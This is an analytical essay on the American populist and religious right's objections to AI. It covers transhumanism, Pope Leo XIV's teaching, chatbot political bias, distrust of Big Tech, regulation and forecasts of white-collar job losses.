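The evidence from Huxley is mixed. In his essay, "a few of us" refers to the people in whom the universe has become aware of itself so far, not the people who should benefit from it, and Huxley goes on to say that the human species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". But Hawley had grounds to distrust him, because Huxley was a committed eugenicist who later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and the same essay puts the "quality of people" ahead of quantity. Still, Huxley's opinions can't establish what AI developers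 want now, and Hawley gave no figure to support his claim that "untold numbers" of them share the creed.

### Blasphemy and the image of God

Joe Allen of *War Room* had been making a religious case against transhumanism for some time before Hawley's speech. His 2023 book is titled *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. In Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, he defines transhumanism as the quest "to use science and technology to go beyond the human". He calls the outlook behind it "essentially a religious worldview" in another Blaze Media piece, *There's an insidious movement sweeping across the globe*.

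That last point explains why Allen speaks of blasphemy rather than risk. According to the Christian Broadcasting Network (CBN) item *'Digital Abomination'*, he thinks the technological elite expects science and technology, rather than God, to save humanity. This kind of religion promises salvation and life after death, and would have its own god if someone built a superintelligence. Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines*, which introduces a *War Room* segment by Allen on Elon Musk and the musician Grimes, describes a "new spiritual order" in which humans must ultimately submit to machines. Allen does not think everyone involved is wicked, and he told CBN of "good people constructing a digital abomination".

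Bannon is harsher about the motives of AI developers. In the summer of 2025 he told his listeners that the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" were building AI, and named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Musk and Altman as three of them. He said they wanted money, power and "eternal life" because they did not believe in the principles of the Judeo-Christian West. Salon also reported that Bannon had called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, which in the Gospels is the one sin God does not forgive. Allen told Salon that Bannon meant this more literally than Allen himself would.

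Bannon can't know what these men privately hope for, but a little public evidence supports him. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI might help double the human lifespan, which is a step toward eternal life, though well short of it.

Allen told CBN that the merger of humans and machines already consists of "billions using smartphones" and will progress to wiring brains to AI. By that definition, most of the *War Room* audience are early transhumanists. Allen could answer that he is describing a trend, but he would still need to say where people should stop, because a hearing aid and a brain implant both join a body to a machine.

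Many Christians start instead from the belief that Steinhauser described, that God made people in his image. How far AI threatens that belief depends on what the image is, and theologians have long disagreed about that. If it is the power to reason, a machine that reasons better than people seems to surpass them in the quality that set them apart. If it is a relationship with God, or a task that God gave them, a cleverer machine reduces a person's worth no more than a cleverer neighbour does.

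The Vatican stressed the difference between people and machines in a document on AI in January 2025, under Pope Francis. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, quotes its description of AI as "but a pale reflection of humanity". The Vatican called it idolatry to put something made by humans in God's place. It thought AI might be more seductive than the idols of scripture, which had mouths but could not speak.

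If God gives people their worth, no company can take it away, so it is unclear how AI could threaten human dignity. Most believers would reply that companies and governments can still treat people as if they had no worth, for instance by letting software decide who lives. Hawley's view is less clear. He grounded human worth in being God's creature, but he also called a good job "the heart" of a life well lived, and people who are retired or too disabled to work don't have one. He could answer that a man without work loses his liberty but not his worth. His speech treats the two separately, though not always.

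### The evangelical letter

The letter that evangelical leaders sent Trump in May 2025 is much more favorable to AI. Its signatories were the Reverend Johnnie Moore, who had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and the Reverend Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at his 2017 inauguration. They told Trump he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and suggested an ethical council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

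Moore and Rodriguez wanted the country to develop "powerful AI tools" quickly to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody ...". They raised theological questions about creating an intelligence greater than man's and said that nearly all religions warn against a world without work, but they condemned neither as blasphemy. Allen sees the smartphone as already part of the problem, whereas the two ministers welcome very capable AI as long as it remains a tool.

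The ministers also insisted that America must win the AI race, though not "at any cost". Perrigo reported in TIME that Trump's advisers understood the race as one to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does any task better than a human expert. If that is the race, winning it seems to require building something much like the machine the ministers oppose. They could mean a race to build better tools, which a country might win without building such a machine. But the letter has no plan in case China builds one anyway.

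The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, passed the letter to journalists, and the ministers' distinction between tools and uncontrollable machines resembles the institute's own. This does not mean their faith is insincere. Both men had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump, and it was easier to warn him about losing control of AI than to tell him that his inauguration guests were committing blasphemy.

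### Pope Leo XIV

Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, has developed the dignity argument further than any politician, though he belongs to no American party and some of his proposals would appal American nationalists. Within weeks of his election in May 2025, he had spoken of defending "human dignity, justice and labor" in a new industrial revolution. The following March, a Vatican theological commission published *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), which discusses transhumanism and also posthumanism, a family of ideas in which human beings have no special place. One of its headings includes the phrase "shaping one's identity starting from the body given", which is nearly the opposite of treating the body as something to be revised.

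Two months later, Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) opens with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building another kind of city. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to reach heaven by building a tower. The encyclical calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives underlying the technology. It describes the "authentic" way of becoming more than human as grace, God's free gift.

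Hawley's lesson from Gilgamesh was roughly that people should be content with what they are. Leo does not tell them this, since Christians also hope to overcome death, but as something God does for them. The tech right can appeal to that hope. Peter Thiel, an investor and a Christian, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that Christians should criticize transhumanism for not going far enough, since it changes the body and leaves the soul alone. Thiel would change both. Leo objects to Babel because its builders think they can do without God, so improving the tower would not answer his objection.

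The encyclical is also political. *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reported that Leo wanted strong rules and wanted developers to put the common good before profit. He presented the encyclical in person on 25 May, beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that talks with industry leaders had persuaded him that AI "needs to be disarmed", according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). Some of those leaders had warned him about autonomous weapons that humans could not effectively govern.

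Leo kept returning to the subject over the following months. On 21 August he told lawmakers that AI and human dignity was "one of the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*). He said that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). American social conservatives could have said the same about the family. His warning about domination is closer to Hawley's fear of the tech barons, but Leo also warned of "economic colonialism", a phrase rarely heard at the National Conservatism Conference.

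In September Pope Leo contradicted Trump, who had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Leo told reporters that experts' concerns were not "fake news", though he said he was not "in panic mode", according to Winfield in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) adds that he criticised technology executives who want no guardrails.

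Leo made his most specific statement on 30 October, at a Vatican meeting co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute. He said that machines are tools, not persons, that they should have no legal status, and that nobody should delegate life-or-death decisions to them. But he said the "most urgent" task was to find international institutions with the power to put ethical principles into practice through shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). On 2 December he asked Nobel peace laureates to help make technology serve "human dignity and fraternity" rather than domination or violence, according to the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument'*.

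Denying machines legal status is the easiest of these demands to turn into law, and Hawley asked for something similar when he said that only humans should enter into contracts. Supporters fear that a company could escape responsibility for a decision by blaming its software. An opponent can point out that the law already counts corporations as persons, and nobody thinks this makes them human. A harder objection is that some future AI might be able to suffer, in which case a law that treated it purely as a tool would be cruel. Leo's teaching that machines are not persons answers this objection only for people who accept that teaching.

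These critics would react differently if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly. Moore and Rodriguez would lose their main objection, because somebody would know how to control it. Hawley would be more alarmed, because that control would belong to a tech baron. Allen would still see the machine as an idol. Leo would want to know who could hold the owners to account, and whether they had given the machine the power to kill.

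### Is transhumanism the wrong enemy?

Some conservatives thought the subject was a distraction. Later in September 2025, The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* called transhumanism "a fringe notion" that conservatives believe is more important than it is. The article criticised Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who had told the conference that transhumanism was an existential threat to human dignity and came from the "boardrooms of hell". It argued that the right has lacked a unifying enemy since the end of communism, and that Hawley wanted transhumanism to fill that role so he could promote a populism friendly to trade unions. It also argued that Trump's movement grew out of anger about immigration, globalism and left-wing cultural politics, none of which transhumanists caused.

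The article's sharpest point is that "transhumanism" can mean either the antics of Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur famous for trying not to age, or technological growth in general. Johnson is "mostly harmless", and most conservatives want growth. Critics who move between the two meanings can make ordinary engineering sound sinister, as Allen's remark about smartphones does.

The argument about immigration is less convincing. The writer hopes that America will need fewer migrants because robots will pick fruit and AI will do the coding now done by foreign workers on H-1B visas. He or she thus accepts Hawley's prediction that machines will replace workers, and welcomes it when the workers are foreign, but does not explain why employers would replace only foreign workers. The writer also warns that China will press ahead if America restrains itself. Those who appeal to dignity can reply only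 that some victories are not worth having.

Transhumanism is probably fringe among the public, but it is fairly common among the few people who will make most of the decisions about advanced AI. Altman wrote in 2017 that a merger of people and machines was "probably our best-case scenario". Musk founded Neuralink, which puts implants in brains, partly to let humans keep up with AI. When Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes. Johnson, the article's example, builds no frontier models, so he is a poor guide to the people who do. Three famous men are also too few to show how common the idea is across the industry.

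A year later, Nicastro (2026) was far more worried in an article for the same magazine. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* called for a political response after Amodei and others in the industry warned of losing control of AI. It noted that Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had just headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The two articles conflict less than they seem to, because the first had accepted basic rules against a machine takeover, and Nicastro was worried about catastrophe, not about rich men's hopes of living to 200.

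James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, criticized Hawley on different grounds. In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) compared him to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and he mocked the idea of a "transhumanist plot" against working people. He recalled that Hawley had complained in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019 that American innovators no longer tried to cure diseases, transform travel or reach the stars. Since then, Pethokoukis wrote, the industry had revived American spaceflight, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI that might achieve all three of the goals Hawley named.

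"Luddite" is too strong a word for Hawley, who said he wanted AI to make workers more productive, though it fits his proposal that only humans should drive cars and trucks. The comparison with 2019 is a stronger criticism. In the 2025 speech, he listed "curing every known disease" among the things transhumanists enthuse about. If a cure for cancer is a noble ambition, he needs a way to distinguish healing from transcendence, and he didn't offer one. Conservatives have tried before. President George W. Bush's bioethics council examined the distinction in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* and found it useful but hard to apply. Ageing is the hardest case, because it is a normal part of life and also a cause of most fatal diseases.

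Hawley had anticipated the charge that he was imagining a plot. He said AI "is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe". A manager who replaces a call centre with a chatbot wants to cut costs and has probably never heard of transhumanists such as Julian Huxley. But if thousands of managers do the same, ordinary people may end up with less work, less income and less say, and the owners of the machines with more, even if nobody intends it. Hawley attributes this outcome to transhumanism.

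This is a good answer to the charge that transhumanism is fringe, since it no longer matters how many transhumanists there are. But if beliefs don't matter, then the material about Gilgamesh, Huxley and eternal life proves nothing about AI, and Hawley has to show that AI really will move wealth and power away from ordinary people. That economic prediction could turn out to be false, and Hawley himself called it "only one possible future". His office seems to have recognized that the argument depends on this prediction, because it put "AI Threatens the Working Man" in its headline and left transhumanism for the text below.

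The reply is a much weaker defense of Allen and Bannon's argument. They accuse people of worshipping a false god, and worship requires some belief, so the accusation doesn't fit the manager with the chatbot, even though he may be wronging his staff.

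## How does distrust of Big Tech become an argument about AI?

Hawley's prediction that AI will enrich a few owners at everyone else's expense is more alarming to people who already distrust those owners, and many conservatives distrusted them before ChatGPT existed. After the riot at the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts while he was still president. During the pandemic, Facebook and YouTube removed posts about COVID that contradicted health authorities. For a few months, until May 2021, Facebook also removed claims that the virus was man-made. Conservatives concluded that a handful of companies could silence a president and suppress debate about an open scientific question.

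### From bans to chatbots

Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump and now works for a group called Humans First, applied this grievance to AI in a Washington Times opinion piece (2026). She wrote that the "same billionaires who censored conservatives for years" now expect to be the stewards of Trump's movement. She then discussed lost jobs, electricity bills, children's suicides and the danger of losing control of AI. The billionaires' record gives her readers a reason to doubt the companies' assurances about any of these issues.

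People who think the tech companies abused their control over what users could post and read in 2021 will expect them to abuse the greater influence that chatbots give them. A chatbot writes the answer itself, and people who use it for homework or news may never look at another source. If employers also replace staff with the same companies' software, those companies will have power over people's incomes as well as their information.

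Past conduct is reasonable evidence, but only some of the companies building AI also ran the platforms. Google and Meta did, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no social network in 2021 and banned nobody. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored Trump's account. The bans also had less effect than conservatives feared, since Trump won the next election he entered. Bannon told The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, that his podcast was "banned everywhere" and also that it was the second most popular in the nation. He said audiences will find content they want.

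Conservatives can reply that the companies changed their behaviour only when power changed hands. Bannon argued this in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025), an interview in which he said Zuckerberg, Bezos and Andreessen had "surrendered" because they saw that the game was over. If the companies give way to whoever is winning, they could turn against conservatives again.

### Political bias

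Users know when their account disappears, but they usually don't know when a chatbot gives them a slanted answer. Carlson had described this danger in 2023, and in February 2024 Google gave conservatives a vivid example. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of America's founders, popes, Vikings or German soldiers of 1943 often got people of the wrong race or sex. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

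Google's engineers had built a preference into the product before any user typed a word, without a moderator deleting anything, so conservatives could now object to the AI itself as well as to its owners. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, Jon Stokes, a technology writer who co-founded an AI company, explains how this happens. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then pay people to rate its answers, and adjust it to produce more of the kind these people prefer. Stokes quotes OpenAI's admission that this fitted an early model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". He compares the process to old quarrels over which books belong in a canon, and objects that a few unelected people, probably in their twenties, are settling such questions for billions.

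Trump acted on the complaint in July 2025 with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not name Gemini, but its first example of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (Axios, 2025).

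The order is milder than that remark. It covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote that officials should hesitate to regulate how private models work. In December 2025 his budget director set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Vendors must supply their usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the standing instructions a developer gives its model, or for results from tests that ask the model matched political questions. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract. The rules exempt national security systems and free open-source models, and they lapse after two years unless the budget director extends them. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*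 that the rules do not forbid any particular model.

This kind of disclosure is useful to buyers of any party. Brookings, a think tank, raised the harder question of what freedom from "ideological dogmas" means in practice. Under this order, a federal official decides which answers are ideological, a kind of power conservatives objected to when platforms had it.

Good evidence supports the complaint that chatbots lean left. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that used more than two dozen political questions developed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Musk's Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social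 network Gab, also leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini, the main target of this complaint in 2024, presented both sides 93% of the time.

These results make a deliberate plot less likely, because it is hard to believe that DeepSeek, Musk and Gab all set out to promote progressive views. The lean more likely comes from shared training text or methods. Gemini's score suggests that a company can reduce the lean, so leaving it in place is partly a choice.

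Another study, by Forum AI, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. The two tests gave different results for Grok, perhaps because arguing about a policy is a different task from reporting the news. Forum AI also found factual errors, which may matter more to voters than slant, in nearly 36% of answers about elections and in nearly 52% of Grok's.

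Vance took up the complaint in a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026, accusing the makers of nearly every major model of building secular, progressive views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that the charge seemed to spare Musk, the one owner "who’s been caught doing it". In May 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Molloy is accusing Vance of hypocrisy, but the Grok episode also gives conservatives a better argument than Vance's, because it showed that someone with the right access, whatever their politics, can change overnight what millions of people read.

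### Who controls the country?

Hawley and Bannon also make a broader argument that applies even to a neutral chatbot, since it would still collect its users' secrets and make money for its owner. In his September 2025 speech, Hawley said that each of the technology industry's recent inventions "operates as a power transfer, and all of it one-way". He listed smartphones that addict children, platforms that record every click, and algorithms that turn people's attention into something to sell. He added that the companies "decide who can speak and who not", and presented AI as the next and largest transfer.

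By June 2026, Hawley was describing AI as "a question of self-government". In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), he wrote that Big Tech wants a "technocratic oligarchy". As evidence, he cited his own GUARD Act, which met pressure against a Senate floor vote after a committee had approved it unanimously. This is suggestive, though many bills with broad support never get a floor vote.

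Bannon traces his distrust to the financial crisis of 2008, when his father sold his long-held AT&T shares and the government rescued the banks. He told Inskeep that America has two sets of oligarchs, one on Wall Street and one in Silicon Valley, and that the second believes in "techno-feudalism" rather than self-government. The term suggests that people now live on the platforms as peasants lived on a lord's land, with permission and for a fee. He told The Harvard Salient that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter had no competitors because the Justice Department had let them become monopolies. He said these companies were now asking for at least $500 billion of public money to beat China in AI, which he called a bailout. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he told a Washington audience in September 2026 that Americans would no longer be "supplicants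 to the oligarchs".

Writing for Blaze Media, Stokes points out that the so-called oligarchs feud in public, and that Andreessen and Thiel see themselves as opponents of Big Tech. Rivals limit each other's power a little, but they can compete for customers and still agree that nobody should regulate them. Some of the accused also share the worry. Stokes quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that things become "kind of scary" without it.

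### A sense of betrayal

Many social conservatives grew more distrustful of the technology companies after the companies moved to Trump's side. Ehrett writes that the sight of the technology chiefs at Trump's inauguration recalled "once-hostile chieftains brought to heel by the might of Rome". Bannon saw it the same way at the time and said that Trump "broke them". But conservatives who thought the companies had submitted to Trump then found them making policy. About a year after the inauguration, Bannon asked Blaze Media whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country.

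Ehrett traces the trouble to the terms of the alliance. Boyle, the investor who proposed it, thought technologists and traditionalists shared an enemy in uncontrolled state power. Their main joint project was the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's campaign to shrink federal agencies, which Ehrett calls brilliant in principle. But shrinking the government does not restrain companies. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the data company Palantir offered conservatives a more nationalist bargain, in which the industry would work closely with the state for the good of the country. Ehrett finds this appealing but self-serving, and says the "national interest" has mostly meant "a blank check" for the industry.

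Ehrett also describes a meeting at which a prominent investor promised that AI would create a great many small businesses. Ehrett chased him down the hallway to ask what kind. The investor looked nonplussed, then said he meant AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett thought of the single mother who would lose her job to one of them and could not wait years for a basic income. One investor's answer is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it explains why Ehrett stopped believing that he and the industry shared the same interests.

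Rachel Bovard, who gave the "boardrooms of hell" speech, told Blaze Media that she had just spent decades escaping a coalition run by libertarians who did not share her values, and that she did not want Thiel to lead the next one. A May 2026 article listed on Fortune's *Steve Bannon* page reports that technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, though much of his movement favours regulation.

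"Betrayal" may be too strong a word, because the investors had hidden very little. Andreessen published his manifesto nine months before he endorsed Trump. Some conservatives had hoped for more. First Things' *A New Fusionism*, for example, welcomed an alliance of social conservatives and "right-wing progressives". According to City Journal, a common enemy did more than any theory to hold libertarians and traditionalists together during the Cold War. The new partners' common enemy was the liberal establishment, and after it lost the 2024 election they had less reason to overlook their differences.

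### Section 230 and property in data

Hawley wants to let ordinary people sue the companies. His first proposal is to repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for users' posts and for good-faith decisions to remove them. Many conservatives think the law let the platforms silence people without consequences.

Repealing Section 230 would probably disappoint the conservatives who want it, because a platform that could be sued over its users' posts would have a reason to delete more of them, starting with the controversial ones. Trump would still have had a weak case over his suspension, because the First Amendment gives private companies wide freedom to choose what they publish. Repeal would also do little about AI, since chatbots may not qualify for the protection. Hawley's narrower 2023 bill, which would deny AI companies immunity under Section 230, fits the problem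 better. *Hawley Calls for 'Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing' Future at Tech Conference*, from his Senate office, presents the bill alongside his call to revive private lawsuits as a check on Big Tech.

His second proposal is to give people property rights in "specific forms of data" and make companies liable for using that data. He calls AI training "the largest copyright theft in the history of the world" and says that models have trained on enough copyrighted work to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. Blaze Media's *'Transhumanist goals'* reports that he also told his audience, falsely, that the models had already taken in every published word in every known language. In July 2025 he had co-sponsored a bill to stop companies from training on copyrighted works without permission.

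Authors have a fair complaint, because nobody asked or paid them. In June 2025 a federal judge gave a mixed answer to the legal question of whether this amounts to theft. He held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A property right may be worth little to other people, because one person's posts add almost nothing to a model and most people would sign the right away by clicking "agree". The remedy could also strengthen the companies that Hawley wants to weaken, because Google could afford licences for everything it needed and a new company might not.

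### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

The tech right makes the same objection to AI regulation in general. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, Vance said the heads of leading AI companies often came to Congress to warn of terrible dangers and ask for rules. He worried that rules written under such pressure would help those companies rather than consumers. In an October 2025 post on X, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

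As in other industries, safety tests, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so the burden falls hardest on small firms. Large firms can also afford to help write the rules. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, economists found that websites dropped many smaller technology suppliers and that Google's relative share grew. The licences that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, a few months after Altman asked Congress for licensing, are an obvious target for the criticism that regulation favours large firms.

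This answer is strongest when it starts from conservatives' own grievance. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2024 that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta in 2021 to remove posts about COVID. If he was right, the platforms were partly carrying out the government's wishes, and officials could pressure three licensed AI companies more easily than three hundred unlicensed ones. The tech right fears that activists would use safety rules in the same way. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and said it might force models to give false answers. On this view, conservatives who resent the pressure on Meta have especially strong reason to oppose an AI regulator.

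But AI was concentrated before anyone regulated it, because chips and data centres cost so much, and lawmakers can exempt small developers from safety rules. If those rules helped the largest companies so much, it would be odd for so much of the industry to spend money against candidates who support them. Some companies may favour rules that suit them and fight the rest, so neither Anthropic's support nor its rivals' opposition shows whether a particular rule is good. The objection that regulation benefits the largest companies is also much weaker against liability for harm to children, which needs no licence.

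### Where distrust leads

Regulation takes power from companies and gives it to officials, so people who distrust both elites have to decide which to trust less. Hawley writes that "a country governed by experts is not a republic", yet he wants the government to inspect frontier AI systems, which only experts could do. Bannon told Inskeep that he had wanted for a decade to deconstruct the administrative state, but he told The Harvard Salient that AI would need "some regulatory apparatus". *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon would rather Trump acted alone than wait for Congress. That would be quicker, but it would give the same power to the next president, who may be a Democrat.

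Antitrust law seems to suit populists better, because a court can break up a company without telling a chatbot what to say. Bannon's claim that the Justice Department backed off is out of date. Trump's first administration sued Google in 2020, and a judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally monopolised search. But the judge declined to break Google up, and another judge rejected the government's case against Meta in 2025. Competition also may not remove bias, since rival companies have produced chatbots with similar political leanings.

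Stokes favours open models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machine. They are the most direct answer to censorship, because users who dislike a model's politics can retrain it, and no company can cut them off. But open models conflict with almost everything else populists want. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards for children, and there may be no company to check ages or pay damages. China can download the models too, although Bannon wants "no free ride off American technology".

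Having no new rules appeals to those who fear the state most, because customers can leave a chatbot they dislike more easily than citizens can leave a government. Hawley and Bannon would answer that voters can at least remove a government, but they can't remove Zuckerberg. Even people who agree on that can want very different policies. At the Washington event in September 2026, Bernie Sanders attacked the same billionaires as Bannon, then called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether.

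## What does the populist right say AI will do to workers?

Populists fear that AI will take away the jobs that let ordinary people support a family without relying on anyone more powerful. Hawley put this at the top of his list of dangers in a February 2026 interview with Compact, a political magazine. He wants AI to be a "tool of augmentation" and fears it will be a "tool of replacement". A trucker, for example, could use software to plan his route, or lose his job to software that drives the truck.

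### Work as a calling

Hawley's case is more moral than economic. He borrows the Puritan idea of a vocation, or calling, which is work that serves a community, supports a family and gives a person independence. In his 2025 speech, Hawley said that God gave Adam and Eve purposeful work when he created them. He also made the political argument that a republic needs independent citizens, and that a man without work has to depend on somebody else because he cannot provide for his wife, his children or his own future. He told Compact that the right to vote every two or four years is not enough to make a person free.

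Hawley thinks money can't make up for a lost job. Some technology leaders favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem", Hawley wrote in June 2026. He thinks the payment makes the problem worse, because the man is no longer earning his place in society.

Economists usually start by asking whether total income rises. Suppose an insurer replaces its call centre with software. If the staff find other jobs, the country has the same insurance plus whatever they now produce. The government could tax part of the gain and compensate anyone left worse off. Populists reply that governments seldom pay this compensation, and that money would not replace a calling even if they did.

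Research on layoffs gives the populists some support. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had long-term earnings losses averaging about 25% a year. Sullivan and Till von Wachter later found higher death rates among such workers. But these people lost income as well as work, so the research doesn't show how they would have fared on a generous basic income.

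The claim about independence is weaker, because an employee depends on a boss who can dismiss him. In First Things' *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*, Hawley's example of a policy that made Americans independent is the Homestead Act of 1862, which offered settlers 160 acres of public land. The settlers became independent by owning land, and a modern version might give every citizen shares in AI companies. Hawley could reply that the settlers had to work their land. But a mother who raises her children at home earns no wage, and most social conservatives would say she has a vocation. A basic income might help more families afford that.

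Some Democrats also prefer jobs to cash. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues that workers can demand better pay when employers compete for them. He wants to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Hawley's argument does not rule out longer benefits, since the people receiving them would still be looking for work.

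### Where the numbers come from

In the 2025 speech Hawley said that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", along with twice as many drivers for companies like Uber. He expected AI-enabled robots to automate factories next, and jobs in banks, customer service and fast food to go too. He added that a chief executive had predicted that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. According to UnHerd (2025), he asked, "Where exactly are the new jobs supposed to come from?" He suggested sweeping floors in data centres or mining rare earths in Greenland.

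The trucker figure is a count of people who have the job, not a forecast of how many will lose it. The Census Bureau used the same number in 2019, and it included delivery-truck drivers. Hawley mentioned delivery drivers separately, so he probably counted some people twice. The Labor Department counts a little over 2 million drivers of heavy trucks, whose long motorway journeys are the easiest to automate. Hawley's figure for Uber-style drivers, about 7 million, is close to the number of drivers and couriers Uber reports worldwide.

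Hawley gave no source for "near instantly". The company Aurora had started hauling freight without drivers in Texas only a few months before he spoke. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), written by Bernie Sanders's Democratic minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, gives a lower estimate, that 47% of truck drivers could lose their jobs over ten years. That estimate is poor evidence because the staff got it by asking ChatGPT.

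Anthropic's Amodei made the white-collar prediction in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He also warned that unemployment could rise to 10–20% in one to five years. When Hawley introduced a bill on AI and jobs that November, he said that "experts project" unemployment of 10–20%, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025). Those figures match Amodei's, so he may be the only expert behind them. Amodei knows what his company's models can do, but he also sells them, and warning that they could do half of all junior office work is also a way to advertise them.

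Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Amodei was avoiding specific predictions and instead wrote of "unusually painful" disruption. His company published new numbers that September, when it outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market. AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs within four years, according to Jassem (2026). That figure covers all white-collar jobs, not just junior ones, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier forecast.

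Bannon took up Amodei's warning as soon as it appeared. He told his *War Room* audience to expect "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30", according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). He and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk both predicted that job losses would be a top issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* describes Bannon as furious that Trump was speeding up AI while some of his strongest supporters feared for working-class jobs. Bannon stresses administrative, managerial and technical jobs more than Hawley does, because people in their twenties need them to get started. This fits the vocation argument, since many people also hope to marry and buy a home in those years.

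### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

So far the evidence supports Bannon's worry about young office workers much better than Hawley's about truckers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The country had about 31.9 million such jobs, roughly 4.5% below the expected total. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

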